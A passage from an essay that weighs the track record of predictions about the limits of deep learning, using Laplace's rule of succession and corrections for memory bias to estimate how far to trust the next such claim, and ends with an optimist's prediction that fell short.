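Another critic there wanted forecasters to compare their predictions carefully with failed predictions about earlier technologies, and to explain why the same blind spots can't occur with AI. That request is reasonable, and it applies equally to people who predict a limit.

### How far to trust the next claim

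Four of the claims above named something that deep learning would not do, or not at any practical size, and later systems did it. They are Chollet's on software, Marcus's and the 2021 study's on common sense, and the MATH estimate. Laplace's rule of succession gives a cautious way to extrapolate from a short record. If h claims out of n have held, the chance that the next one holds is

(h + 1) / (n + 2)

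With h = 0 and n = 4, the chance is 1/6, or 17 per cent.

This figure is probably too low, because people enjoy retelling failed predictions. If people are three times as likely to remember a failed claim as one that held, the odds should rise from 1 to 5 to 3 to 5, a probability of 38 per cent. The four failures also weren't independent, because large language models overturned all of them. If we count them as a single failure, the rule gives 33 per cent, and correcting for memory in the same way raises that to 60. A plausible range is therefore 17 to 60 per cent, too wide to justify dismissing the next claim without reading it.

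Any such count is also biased against claims that something will never happen. No such claim can have been confirmed by 2026, even if some have been refuted, because someone could still refute it later. A record of these claims would show only failures and open cases even if most of them were true.

Marcus's ten concerns are a better sample in one respect, because he wrote the whole list in advance, so nobody could later leave out the ones that held up. After almost nine years, developers have largely overcome three, or as many as seven if partial progress counts. A reasonable starting estimate is therefore that a weakness critics identify in today's models has roughly even odds of remaining in nine years. But the weaknesses that persisted didn't stop progress elsewhere, so a critic who correctly identifies a lasting weakness may still be wrong that it limits overall progress.

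Optimists have a mixed record too. Marcus quotes Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher, as saying in 2016 that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI could probably automate it "either now or in the near future". Most people can read a clock face in about a second. The Decoder reports that in Stanford's 2026 AI Index, a model good enough to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad read analogue clocks correctly only 50.1 per cent of the time.
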